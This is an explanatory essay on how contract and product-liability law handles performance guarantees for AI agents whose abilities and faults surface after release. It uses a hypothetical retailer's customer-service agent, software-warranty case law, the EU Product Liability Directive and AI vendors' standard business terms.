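# Performance guarantees for AI systems whose abilities are discovered after release

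## What a performance guarantee is, and why AI seems to rule one out

A performance guarantee is an enforceable promise about how well a product or service will work, or how it will behave. Boiler makers, builders and cloud-computing companies all give them. The buyer learns what the seller will take responsibility for, and can claim money, repair or a refund if the product falls short. Lawyers usually call these guarantees warranties, service levels or indemnities, depending on their legal form.

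AI sellers have trouble guaranteeing performance because they often learn what a system can do, and how it fails, only after releasing it. Developers train modern AI models on large amounts of data instead of writing a rule for each case. Users then find abilities that nobody had noticed (a "capability overhang"), and testers with better prompts or tools get more out of a model than earlier tests showed (the "elicitation gap").

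The difficulty is greater with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in other software with little human involvement. A customer who asks a chatbot for a draft can read it before using it, so the vendor has some excuse for not taking responsibility for the text. But an agent that decides refunds saves money only if nobody has to check every refund. In *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), the law firm Faegre Drinker compares buying an agent to outsourcing, where the contractor is responsible for its staff's work. Yet the firm reports that most agent contracts are still ordinary software subscriptions, in which the vendor typically promises only that the service will be available.

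Suppose a retailer buys an AI agent to answer 100,000 customer messages a month. The retailer wants the agent to resolve at least 60% of the messages, get at most 2% of its refund decisions wrong, and never disclose another customer's data. The agent would then have to resolve at least 60,000 messages a month and, if one message in ten calls for a refund decision, make no more than 200 wrong refund decisions.

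### The legal forms of a guarantee

Much of the vocabulary comes from American sales law, whose main text is Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on the sale of goods that every state except Louisiana has enacted. Courts have applied Article 2 to packaged software, though some have treated custom software as a service outside it, according to FindLaw's *Performance Warranties in Computer Contracts*, a guide from about 1997. An agent that the retailer reaches over the internet may also count as a service, but the lawyers who draft its contract still use the terms of sales law.

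An express warranty is a promise the seller states about the product. Under the New York State Senate's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample*, the state's version of the rule, a seller can make one by asserting a fact, describing the goods or showing a sample, if this becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller need not use the word "guarantee" or intend to give one, but mere opinion and praise do not count. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, which reprints the code drafters' explanations with notes on local cases, includes a seller who breached an express warranty by describing a crane's treads as 30 inches wide when they were 24. A supplier who tells the retailer during negotiations that the agent resolves 60% of messages has probably given an express warranty too. A sales demonstration is harder to classify. The drafters' test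 is whether the seller showed a sample to suggest what the goods are like or to fix what they must be.

An implied warranty is a promise about quality that the law adds to a sale unless the seller validly excludes it. The warranty of merchantability binds merchants who deal in the kind of goods being sold. Under the New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty* (2014), those goods must at least be fit for their ordinary purposes. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-315*, a warranty of fitness for a particular purpose arises when the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment to choose them. Both conditions are met when a retailer asks a supplier which of the supplier's AI agents can handle refund disputes and buys the one the supplier picks.

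A disclaimer is a clause in which the seller excludes warranties. Under the New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (2014), conspicuous wording or a phrase such as "as is" will normally remove implied warranties. A buyer who examines the goods before signing also loses implied protection against defects that the examination ought to have revealed. So a retailer that runs a month's pilot before signing keeps that protection, at best, for the faults a pilot would miss. Express warranties are harder to disclaim. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's comments on disclaimers, the drafters wanted courts to ignore a general disclaimer that contradicts an express warranty. FindLaw describes a 1983 case in which a federal appeals court held that a disclaimer could not override the seller's specifications, which put the speed of its computer terminals at 19,200 baud.

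A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract term that sets a measured level of service and what the buyer gets if the supplier misses it. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, adds in *Cloud Computing* that the parties must also agree on how to measure that level. SLAs usually cover uptime. *Cloud Computing Synopsis and Recommendations*, from the US standards institute NIST, reviewed standard cloud contracts in 2012. Providers promised uptime of 99.5% to 100% and compensated customers for failures with credits towards future service, which they typically capped at between 10% and 100% of the bill for the period. Customers had to claim the credits, and no provider in the survey offered a refund.

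An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. Suppliers often limit it to claims by third parties and usually take over the defence of those claims, as Foley & Lardner's *The Art of Holding Harmless* describes. If the agent reveals a customer's address and the customer sues the retailer, a supplier that has given this kind of indemnity defends the lawsuit and covers the retailer's losses. Ashurst's *Warranties and indemnities* explains that damages for a broken warranty aim to put the buyer where it would have been had the warranty been true, while an indemnity reimburses the loss the buyer has suffered.

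The remedy is whatever the buyer gets on breach. For goods that the buyer has accepted, the ordinary measure in the New York State Senate's *Buyer's Damages for Breach in Regard to Accepted Goods* is a subtraction:

damages = value as warranted − value as delivered

Where the law allows, the buyer can also recover consequential losses, such as lost sales. Suppose the retailer pays $480,000 for a year of service. An agent that resolves 60% of messages would be worth $600,000 to any buyer, but the delivered agent resolves 45% and is worth $450,000. The ordinary measure of damages is the difference, $150,000. If the contract instead limits the retailer to credits of at most 10% of each month's fee, the retailer can get no more than $48,000, and only as a discount on further service from the same agent.

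The New York State Senate's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy* allows the parties to limit the buyer to a refund or repair, and to exclude consequential losses unless the exclusion is unconscionable. Courts do not presume that it is when the loss is commercial. But the drafters insisted on "at least a fair quantum of remedy", in the words of the Hawaii State Legislature's comments on remedies, and if a limited remedy fails of its essential purpose, the ordinary remedies become available again.

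In the retailer's contract the forms might look like this:

| Form | What the supplier promises | What the retailer gets on breach |
|---|---|---|
| Express warranty | The agent resolves at least 60% of messages | The shortfall in value, unless the contract substitutes a refund or repair |
| Implied warranty | Nothing in words; the law adds fitness for ordinary customer service | The same, unless the supplier has disclaimed it |
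| SLA | The agent is online 99.5% of the month | A capped credit |
| Indemnity | The supplier bears claims by customers whose data the agent disclosed | A legal defence and reimbursement |
| Disclaimer | Nothing; the supplier withdraws the implied warranties | Nothing for faults that only those warranties covered |

### Three kinds of promise

For AI, what the supplier promises matters more than the legal form of the promise. A minimum promise is a promise that the system will succeed at a task at least a stated share of the time. The retailer's 60% is one, and so is its 2%, since an agent that gets at most 2% of refund decisions wrong gets at least 98% right. A conduct limit is a promise that the system will not do a stated thing, such as disclose another customer's data. An ability limit is a promise that the system cannot do a stated thing. The retailer has not asked for one, but its security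 staff might want the supplier to promise that the agent cannot retrieve another customer's record, whatever anyone types.

These promises are broken in different ways. One unresolved message doesn't show that a minimum promise has been broken, so checking it requires a count. A single disclosure breaks the conduct limit, and a year without one is encouraging but doesn't establish how the agent will handle an unusual message later. The ability limit can be false from the day of signing even if nothing bad ever happens, and a tester who coaxes the record out of the agent in a laboratory has shown that it was. If an ability limit is true, the matching conduct limit will hold, but the reverse does not follow, because an agent may be able to leak data and never do so. A sentence such as "the agent does not share customer data" could mean either limit, and which one it means determines whether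 a newly discovered ability puts the supplier in breach.

Suppliers can also promise an effort instead of a result. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, distinguish a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts, which requires only the effort a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances (reprinted in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*). A supplier that owes best efforts to keep wrong refund decisions under 2% has met its duty if it makes that effort and ends up at 5%. The next article, also in UNILEX, lists factors for determining which duty the parties meant, including the wording, the price, the risk normally involved in reaching the result and the other side's power to influence it. The last two favour reading AI contracts as promises of effort, because the outcome is uncertain and the retailer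 writes the refund policy and supplies the customer records on which the agent depends. A promise of effort is enforceable, but it covers only the supplier's diligence and doesn't guarantee the agent's performance.

### The argument against guarantees

A promise can be binding even when its outcome is uncertain. In Lecture VIII of *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, argued that a person can make a legally binding promise that it will rain tomorrow. The promisor has no power over the weather but takes the risk, within limits, and pays damages if it does not rain.

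The buyer also doesn't have to believe the promise. In *CBS v. Ziff-Davis Publ. Co* (New York Court of Appeals, 1990), CBS had agreed to pay $362.5 million for a group of magazines whose financial reports the seller warranted. CBS's own review convinced it that the reports were wrong, but the seller insisted on closing, and CBS closed and then sued. The court let the warranty claim go ahead because the test was whether CBS believed it was buying the seller's promise. One judge dissented, arguing that a buyer who trusts its own investigation has not relied on the warranty. On the majority's view, a retailer that privately doubts the 60% figure can still buy a promise of 60%.

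So the case against AI guarantees has to be a practical one. It runs as follows:

1. A guarantee must name behaviour in advance, in terms that an outsider can check.
2. At signing, nobody knows all that the system can do or how it fails.
3. No affordable test shows whether the supplier kept the promise.
4. The system changes while the contract runs.

Therefore the supplier can write only an empty guarantee.

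Holmes's promise of rain avoids all of these problems. Everyone knows what rain is, weather records give the odds, anyone can check the result by looking out of the window, and the climate won't shift before tomorrow is over. The sceptic claims that a promise about an AI agent has none of these advantages.

Premise 1 rests on the need of a court or arbitrator for something to compare with what happened. GAO examined 21 cloud contracts at five federal agencies and found that only 7 met all ten of its recommended practices for SLAs. It warned that without those practices, agencies may be unable to measure a service adequately and so to hold the contractor to account. Even uptime depends on how it is measured. NIST gives the example of a provider that counts availability in 15-minute intervals, so that a service that fails for 14 of the 15 minutes still scores 100%. "Resolved" is even harder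 to measure, because customers stop writing both when they get a good answer and when they give up.

On premise 2, Faegre Drinker contrasts traditional software, where set rules turn inputs into outputs, with agents whose behaviour is probabilistic, depends on context and is harder to anticipate. The retailer's list of terms covers only the failures the retailer has thought of, so it omits cases such as an agent inventing a discount, or customers sharing a phrase that gets a refund approved every time.

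Premise 3 rests on the cost of checking. If an employee takes two minutes to review each message, reviewing all 100,000 takes about 3,300 hours a month, which is full-time work for about twenty people, and the saving that justified the purchase shrinks or disappears. Checking a sample is cheaper and works well enough for common errors, but not for rare ones. If the agent discloses one customer's data once in the month, a random sample of 1,000 messages has a 1% chance of including it. The buyer may not even be able to check, because standard subscription contracts, as Faegre Drinker notes, let the vendor audit the customer but give the customer no right to audit the vendor's system.

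As for premise 4, suppliers retrain and replace their models, so a system tested in January may no longer be in use by June. Thompson Coburn, in *Let's Talk About Warranties in AI Transactions for Health Care Organizations* (2026), advises buyers to obtain a commitment to regular updates and a warranty that updates will not materially reduce what the product does. These two requests conflict if nobody can predict what an update will change. The retailer also changes the system whenever it edits its refund policy or connects another database.

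A careful supplier that accepts all four premises can safely promise something vague or something easy, such as uptime, or it can promise a great deal and cap the remedy so low that a breach costs it almost nothing. It could also give a firm promise with full damages, but its price would have to cover failures it cannot estimate, and the retailer would probably not pay that price. The safe promises are close to what the drafters of Article 2 called a "pseudo-obligation", and the drafters thought buyers were unlikely to intend to pay a real price for one.

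## What software sellers have owed buyers for hidden faults

Software companies faced a similar problem decades before AI agents. Nobody can find every bug in a large program before selling it, so a seller that promises a working program takes on a risk it cannot measure. American sellers mostly responded by excluding warranties and capping what buyers could recover, and courts usually enforced those terms.

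### How disclaimers and caps became standard

A federal appeals court held in *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991) that software counts as goods under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, and in other cases the two sides agreed that the code applied. The code gave buyers express and implied warranties (sections 2-313 to 2-315) and gave sellers rules on disclaiming warranties (2-316) and limiting remedies (2-719). A seller could put a disclaimer and a limit on remedies in the printed licence that came with the disks, but it was uncertain whether a licence in a sealed package bound a buyer who had already placed an order.

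*MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (Supreme Court of Washington, 2000) reviewed the main cases on whether licence terms packaged with software bind the buyer, which had gone both ways. In *Step-Saver v. Wyse* (1991), a company ordered software by telephone, and each package arrived with a licence on the box that disclaimed warranties. The appeals court treated the licence as a proposal to change an existing contract, so the disclaimer had no effect. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a different appeals court enforced terms inside the box because the buyer could read them and return the software for a refund. A year later, the same court applied this reasoning to a computer ordered by phone. Where courts followed *ProCD*, a seller could add a disclaimer and a cap on liability to a sale by putting them in the package.

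### Mortenson v. Timberline

M.A. Mortenson, a national construction contractor, used a Timberline program that compared subcontractors' bids and found the cheapest combination that covered the work. In July 1993 Mortenson ordered eight copies of a new version through a local dealer, and that December it used the program to price a hospital project in Seattle. On the day of the bid, the program displayed the message "Abort: Cannot find alternate" 19 times. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the project, and later learned that its price was about $1.95 million lower than it had intended. ENR's *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In* puts the bid at $70 million, so the error was a little under 3%.

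After Mortenson sued, an internal Timberline memo surfaced, dated 26 May 1993, almost seven weeks before Mortenson's order. The memo described a bug that appeared only when four conditions coincided, and concluded that it did not seem to be a major problem. Other customers had apparently run into the same bug, and some had received a newer version. Timberline's lead programmer later acknowledged that reproducing the four conditions closely enough could produce Mortenson's error message.

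Timberline relied on its licence, which excluded lost profits and other consequential losses and capped its liability at the licence fee. Mortenson replied that it had never seen the licence, because the dealer had opened the packages and installed the program. The court assumed this was true and still ruled for Timberline, by seven votes to two. Timberline had printed the licence on the disk pouches and in the manuals, and the program's opening screen referred to it. Mortenson had used Timberline's licensed software for years, and such licences were common in the industry. The majority held that Mortenson had accepted the terms by using the program. The two dissenters thought the contract was complete when the dealer signed Mortenson's purchase order. They would have sent the case back to find out whether Mortenson ever agreed to the licence.

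Mortenson also argued that the cap was unconscionable because Timberline had kept quiet about the bug. The majority answered by citing *Tacoma Boatbuilding*, an earlier decision about faulty boat engines. The judge in that case read the code as treating these clauses as a way to allocate unknown risks, and thought certainty was especially important when the goods are experimental and hard to predict. On this reasoning, the less a seller knows about what its product will do, the stronger its case for a cap, and an AI supplier could make nearly the same argument.

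The reasoning fits the facts of *Mortenson* badly, though. The majority said the doctrine does not address hidden defects discovered after the contract, but the seller, Timberline, had discovered this bug before the contract. In Timberline's favour, the memo described the bug as obscure and minor, so it doesn't show that anyone at Timberline expected a loss like Mortenson's.

The decision does not settle whether a licence protects a seller that has concealed a fault. Mortenson had sued only for breach of warranty. Four months after filing its appeal, it tried to add claims in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence and fraud. The trial court refused, and the Supreme Court of Washington declined to consider the point because Mortenson had left it out of its petition. None of the courts decided whether the program breached a warranty, since the cap would have limited Mortenson to its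 licence fee either way.

### Promises on the website, disclaimers in the licence

Hillman and Barakat (2009), in *Warranties and Disclaimers in the Electronic Age*, measured how often sellers of consumer software made promises in public and withdrew them in the licence. They started with Amazon's 100 best-selling software titles on 5 November 2007. They excluded 34 whose licences they could not find on the seller's website and another 12 that were upgrades or multi-user versions, which left 54 titles from 15 companies. For 53 of the 54, the seller made an express warranty on its website and included a disclaimer in the licence that might cancel all or much of it.

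The disclaimers took three forms:

- In 18 licences the seller withdrew nearly everything. Apple's website said that its operating system could "run Windows on your Mac", while the licence guaranteed only the disk and supplied the software "as is".
- In 21 the seller gave a documentation warranty, a promise that the product will match its published documentation in all material respects. Microsoft promised that Office would perform substantially as described in the materials that came with it. Its website also said that Office supported PDF files, but this counted only if the materials repeated it.
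- In 14 the wording was ambiguous, though the researchers thought courts would probably read it as a disclaimer of the website's promises.

Courts are reluctant to let a general disclaimer defeat an express warranty, so sellers have relied on the parol evidence rule to keep promises on their websites out of the contract. Under this rule, a court will not hear evidence of earlier promises that contradict a written contract if the parties meant the writing to be complete. A clause stating that the licence is the entire agreement gives the court a reason to apply the rule, and the buyer may then be unable to use the website as evidence.

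Hillman and Barakat acknowledged limits in their sample. Amazon updated its list every hour, and 27 titles had changed by 25 November. Two of the licences belonged to other versions of the same product, and one of Microsoft's website claims was on the borderline between a warranty and ordinary boasting. The 34 titles without a posted licence might have differed, but Hillman and Barakat calculated that at least 50 of the 88 titles would have had a disclaimer even if none of those 34 did. Some sellers, including Intuit, offered refunds for a limited time. The study covers what licences contained, not how courts enforced them or how companies treated unhappy customers. Hillman and Barakat accepted that many successful companies stand behind their products to protect their reputations.

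A warranty that software will perform as its documentation describes is only as useful as the documentation. The researchers could obtain only a few user guides without buying the software. Four of them repeated the website's claims in detail, but in two of those four, Adobe also stated that nothing in the guide was a commitment by the company.

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge whom Hillman and Barakat quote, defended such terms on economic grounds in 2008, arguing that harsh terms lead to lower prices in a competitive market. That may be true for bugs in general, since any buyer can expect some and pay less. The argument is much weaker for a bug that only the seller has seen. Mortenson did not know the memo existed, so it could not have bargained for a discount to reflect it.

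### Two attempts at reform

The first attempt favoured sellers. In 1999 the body that drafts uniform laws for the US states approved the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), which began as a proposed Article 2B of the code. UCITA allowed contracts whose terms arrive after the order, and the majority in *Mortenson* cited it as evidence that most of the legal world agreed with them. But only two state legislatures enacted it. *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, a magazine article by the drafters of UCITA's successor, attributes opposition to UCITA partly to its perceived tilt towards business.

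That successor came from the American Law Institute (ALI), a private law-reform organisation. In May 2009 its members approved a book of recommended rules called the *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*. Under section 3.05(b), a seller that receives payment for software warrants that the software has no material hidden defects that the seller knew of at the time of the transfer. A defect is hidden if it would not surface in any testing that the buyer did or should have done, and material if it amounts to a material breach of the agreement. The seller can't disclaim this warranty, but it can avoid liability by disclosing the defect clearly enough for a reasonable user to understand it.

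Hillman (2010) defends the rule, which he helped draft, in *Contract Law in Context*. He quotes the software-testing expert Cem Kaner, who wrote in 2000 that publishers of mass-market software know about a large share, often the vast majority, of the defects that reach customers and choose not to fix them. If Kaner was right, Timberline's memo was not unusual.

Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which usually disagree about software, wrote a joint letter opposing the rule. Software companies objected that it departed from existing law, would increase litigation, and would make notifying every user expensive. They also argued that sellers should be able to disclaim it. The drafters replied that American law already punishes fraudulent concealment and requires people to disclose important facts that the other side cannot discover. Hillman suggested that posting a list on a website or sending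 an email would often be enough to notify users. He added that the rule would not apply to a seller that learned of a problem only after the sale, had not yet had reasonable time to investigate reports, or knew of a bug that users could easily work around.

These exceptions narrow the rule, and Mortenson might have lost under it too. Timberline knew of the bug before the sale, and a buyer's ordinary tests would probably have missed a fault that required four conditions at once. But Timberline could have argued that a rare bug in an otherwise useful program was not a material breach. Mortenson would also have had to persuade the court that a seller cannot use a cap to escape a warranty it cannot disclaim.

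It can be hard to say when a company knows of a bug. Kaner, in *A first look at the proposed Principles of the Law of Software*, supported the rule but asked whether a company "knows" of a bug that it cannot reproduce, or one that a single customer has reported, or 5,000 customers. Michelle Taylor, a reader of the article, raised the more serious problem that companies might test less so that they would have less to disclose. Kaner answered that customers would report the bugs soon after release, and the company would have to disclose them anyway, on top of facing support costs and bad reviews. This answer works for later buyers but does little for the first ones, because the final rule depends on what the seller knew when it transferred the software. Kaner's answer also assumes that customers notice the fault.

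The *Principles* are recommendations, and they become law only where a court adopts them. In 2010 Hillman still described adoption as a possibility, and cited no court that had applied section 3.05(b). A buyer that wants this protection would do better to write it into the contract than to rely on a court.

### Known, findable and undiscoverable faults

The history suggests sorting hidden faults by what the seller knew or could have known. Suppose customers of the retailer's AI agent discover a phrase that always gets a refund approved. The fault was known if the supplier's testers had seen the phrase work and the supplier sold the agent without mentioning it. It was findable if the testers missed it but methods available at the time would have exposed it. It was undiscoverable if no method available at the time could have exposed it.

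The last column of the table gives the position under new European rules, which cover a different set of losses.

| Fault | US implied warranty | ALI section 3.05(b), where a court adopts it | EU Product Liability Directive, for injuries and private property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the seller | Applies unless disclaimed; hiding the fault may also be fraud | Applies if the fault is material and hidden; the seller cannot disclaim it | Applies; the seller cannot exclude it |
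| Findable | Applies unless disclaimed | Does not apply | Applies; the seller cannot exclude it |
| Undiscoverable | Applies unless disclaimed | Does not apply | Does not apply if the seller proves the fault was undiscoverable, except where national law removes this defence |

Goods that are unfit for their ordinary purpose breach an implied warranty even if nobody could have detected the fault. Hillman notes that people dispute how good software must be to meet this standard, because all software has glitches. The dispute rarely matters in practice, since a standard disclaimer removes the warranty for all three kinds of fault. That leaves the buyer with the law against concealment, which covers only known faults. The buyer therefore bears the loss from findable faults, although the seller is usually the one able to look for them. The seller's main reasons to look are commercial, such as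 protecting its reputation and reducing support costs.

A seller breaches an express warranty if the software falls short of what was promised, whether the seller knew of the cause, could have found it, or had no way to discover it. For example, a seller that promised at most 2% of refund decisions would be wrong has broken its promise if 5% are. The seller's knowledge matters only if the remedy is capped and the buyer tries to get around the cap by proving fraud.

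### The European rule for faults nobody could have found

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) reports that the directive's introductory text treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The only software exempted is free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially.

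Only natural persons, meaning human beings as opposed to companies, have a right to compensation. They need not have bought the product. The directive covers these kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that the owner uses exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

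A claimant can recover the financial losses that follow from such damage, but not a purely financial loss. The retailer has no claim when its agent resolves too few messages or gives away refunds, and a customer has none when the agent wrongly refuses a refund. A customer does have a claim if the agent recommends a dangerous mixture of cleaning products and the fumes cause an injury, or if it deletes the customer's family photographs. The retailer may also be sued, because a company that puts its own name on a product and presents itself as the manufacturer is treated as the manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, which are liable for harm to people but not for purely financial losses.

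A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or gain new features after release. They must also consider when the product left the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. An AI supplier that runs its model on its own servers could stay in control until it withdraws the service.

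Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. So a manufacturer cannot defend a faulty June update by showing that the January version was safe.

A separate defence, often called the development risk defence, excuses a manufacturer that proves the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so the manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough. The relevant time is either the release of the product or the period in which the manufacturer controlled it, and the directive does not explain how to choose between them. If courts choose the period of control, a supplier that could still update its agent would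 have to keep up with new testing methods after the sale. The rule that removes the defence about later defects does not affect this one, so an undiscoverable fault in an update can still be excused.

It is unclear how the defence would apply to the refund phrase, or to a phrase that draws out dangerous advice. On a strict reading, both faults were discoverable, because testers could have exposed them by typing in the phrases, which needs no scientific advance. On a more lenient reading, a fault is discoverable only if a practicable search would have found it, and nobody can try every possible message. The wording favours the strict reading, since it refers to the state of knowledge and not to the effort of searching. If courts adopt that reading, the defence will rarely help AI suppliers, because people can reproduce most chatbot failures by sending the right message.

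EU member states can remove the defence that a fault was undiscoverable, either by keeping existing laws that do so or by passing new ones for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, Hungary limits it for medicines and Germany has an exception for genetic engineering. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep it, including Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands. The same undiscoverable fault could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Denmark.

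A clause like Timberline's would not defeat an injured person's claim, because the directive forbids any contract term that limits or excludes the manufacturer's liability to that person. Within the limits of national law, companies can still agree among themselves who ultimately pays, so the retailer could ask its supplier for an indemnity.

Injured people also get help proving their claims. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the supplier to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results, and will presume a defect if the supplier refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely, and the court will presume one unless the supplier rebuts it. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

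The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. Each country must pass its own law to put the directive into effect, and many have been slow to do so. Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished by August 2026 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and twelve without. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. People injured in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the older national rules until the new laws pass.

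Some European politicians want to go further. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among EU lawmakers over whether to bring such rules back.

### What carries over to AI

Software sellers' past arguments apply to AI almost unchanged. A court that follows *Mortenson* already has a reason to enforce the liability caps in contracts for AI agents, because agents are new and hard to predict.

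The law on known faults also applies to AI systems, and may matter more for them than it did for packaged software. AI developers test their models before release and record what goes wrong, so a buyer's lawyers may find many documents like Timberline's memo. A general notice that the agent can make mistakes would probably not count as disclosure under the ALI's rule, because it doesn't identify the defects.

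The main difference from AI systems is that the makers of ordinary software chose its functions in advance and usually wrote them down. Timberline's program was supposed to find the cheapest combination of subcontractors, and anyone with the same bids could check its answer. Whether Apple's operating system could run Windows had a yes-or-no answer. These products shipped with unknown faults, but when someone found one, people could usually agree that it was a fault, and a programmer could then reproduce and correct it.

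People may agree less easily on what counts as a fault in an AI agent. An agent might approve a refund that a strict employee would refuse and a generous one would allow. The documentation may not settle whether this was a fault, and the agent may decide differently if the customer asks again.

This matters less for injuries, because the EU directive compares a product with the safety that people are entitled to expect, and an injured customer can make that comparison without a specification. Commercial buyers are in a weaker position, because the implied warranty depends on a product's ordinary purpose, which is hard to define for a new kind of agent, and section 3.05(b) defines a material defect by what the agreement promises. If the retailer's contract doesn't specify an error rate for refunds, the retailer could obtain test logs showing that the supplier knew 5% of refund decisions were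 wrong and still struggle to prove that this was a defect.

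## What AI suppliers promise today

OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider that sells access to AI models, do not promise a maximum error rate in their standard business terms. A retailer that signs those terms unchanged gets, at best, a warranty that the service matches its documentation, an indemnity against copyright claims and some credit after an outage. A few companies offer stronger promises, by charging only for results or by having an insurer back a stated level of performance.

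The standard terms matter even to a retailer that never deals with these three companies, because many suppliers of AI agents build on another company's model. If the model gets worse and the agent misses a promised 60%, the supplier owes the retailer damages but can recover from the model's developer only what the developer's terms allow.

### Standard terms, clause by clause

In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the contract tracker ConductAtlas (2026), and the agreement still had that date in October (ConductAtlas, *OpenAI Business Terms*, 2026). The newer version very probably keeps the warranty. OpenAI's edition for US government buyers, which the government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026, repeats it word for word.

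The warranty extends to any documentation that OpenAI publishes or gives the customer. Microsoft's old promise for Office was narrower, covering only the materials that came with the software. But developer documentation mostly explains how to use a service, so a service can match it and still get 5% of refund decisions wrong. It is an open question whether a published specification of a model's behaviour also counts as documentation.

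A resolution rate quoted in a sales meeting gives the retailer little protection, because the agreement supersedes earlier communications. The retailer should put its 60% resolution rate in the order form. In the government edition, the order form overrides any other part of the contract that conflicts with it.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* do not warrant that the service will perform as its documentation describes. Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to sign and that signing doesn't break its own corporate rules, and it supplies both the service and the outputs "as is". AWS's customer agreement, last updated in June (AWS, 2026), also supplies its services "as is" and disclaims all warranties to the extent the law allows.

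| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance warranty | The services match their documentation in all material respects | None | None |
| Accuracy | No warranty; the customer must evaluate outputs | No warranty; the customer must evaluate outputs and warn its users | No warranty that services are free of errors |
| Intellectual property claims over outputs | Uncapped indemnity, with exclusions | Uncapped indemnity, with exclusions | Uncapped indemnity, with exclusions, for listed AWS services |
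| Lost profits and other indirect losses | No liability, except in cases such as gross negligence or breach of confidentiality | No liability | No liability |
| Cap on most other claims | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months for the service at fault |

The accuracy clauses leave checking to the customer. Anthropic makes customers responsible for deciding whether an output suits their purpose and where a human should review it. Customers must also tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. A retailer whose agent applies its refund policy must therefore warn shoppers that the agent may be wrong about that policy.

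OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for the actions that "dots" and related agentic features take on their behalf, and for any transactions. Customers must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. AWS's service terms set similar conditions for a preview service that lets agents make payments. The customer must test and monitor the agent and ensure that its transactions are accurate and authorised.

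Such oversight has a price. At two minutes each, reviewing just the retailer's 10,000 monthly refund decisions would take roughly two full-time jobs.

### Who pays when a third party sues

All three suppliers accept one kind of risk without a cap. They defend customers against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property, such as the copyright in a text or picture, and cover whatever the customer is ordered to pay or agrees to in an approved settlement.

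Both companies' coverage for infringement claims has many exclusions. OpenAI does not cover customers that ignored its safety features or should have known that the output was infringing, or output that the customer altered or combined with other companies' products. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from similar combinations, from the customer's inputs, or from using a patented invention that appears in an output. The coverage also does not apply if the agent gives a shopper bad advice.

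AWS's protection depends on which model the customer picks. It covers the output of named services, including Amazon's own Nova models. Models from other developers, which AWS offers through its Bedrock service, come with separate terms. In August 2026, AWS expanded the list of covered services to include two agents, one for running software systems and one for security work, and a product called Amazon Quick (ConductAtlas, 2026).

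The indemnities suggest that suppliers can make firm promises about AI output, since they began offering them without knowing how many copyright suits would follow or how courts would decide them. But suppliers are better placed to cover copyright claims than wrong refunds, because they chose the training data, built the filters and control the defence of each case, and a court decides whether infringement occurred. Whether a refund was wrong depends on the retailer's policy and records, and the supplier may never see the evidence.

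For most other lawsuits, standard terms require the customer to indemnify the supplier. Under the May 2025 agreement, the customer indemnifies OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's applications or content, and "content" includes the model's output. AWS requires customers to cover claims concerning their use of its services. So if the agent reveals a shopper's address and the shopper sues both companies, the retailer, which wanted an indemnity against this event, may instead have to pay the supplier's costs as well as its own.

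### What the liability cap leaves

The cap in all three contracts depends on what the customer has paid over the previous year, so it is lowest at the start, when the customer knows least about how the system will behave. Suppose the retailer pays $40,000 a month and discovers after three months that the agent resolves 45% of messages instead of the 60% promised in the order form. The ordinary measure of damages is $150,000, but the cap is $120,000. After a full year of payments, the cap would be $480,000, enough to cover this loss.

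The cap also limits what a developer can lose if its model fails every customer at once. Each customer can recover no more than a year's fees, so together they can recover at most about one year's revenue from those contracts. Without a cap, claims over one faulty model could total many times what the developer earned from it.

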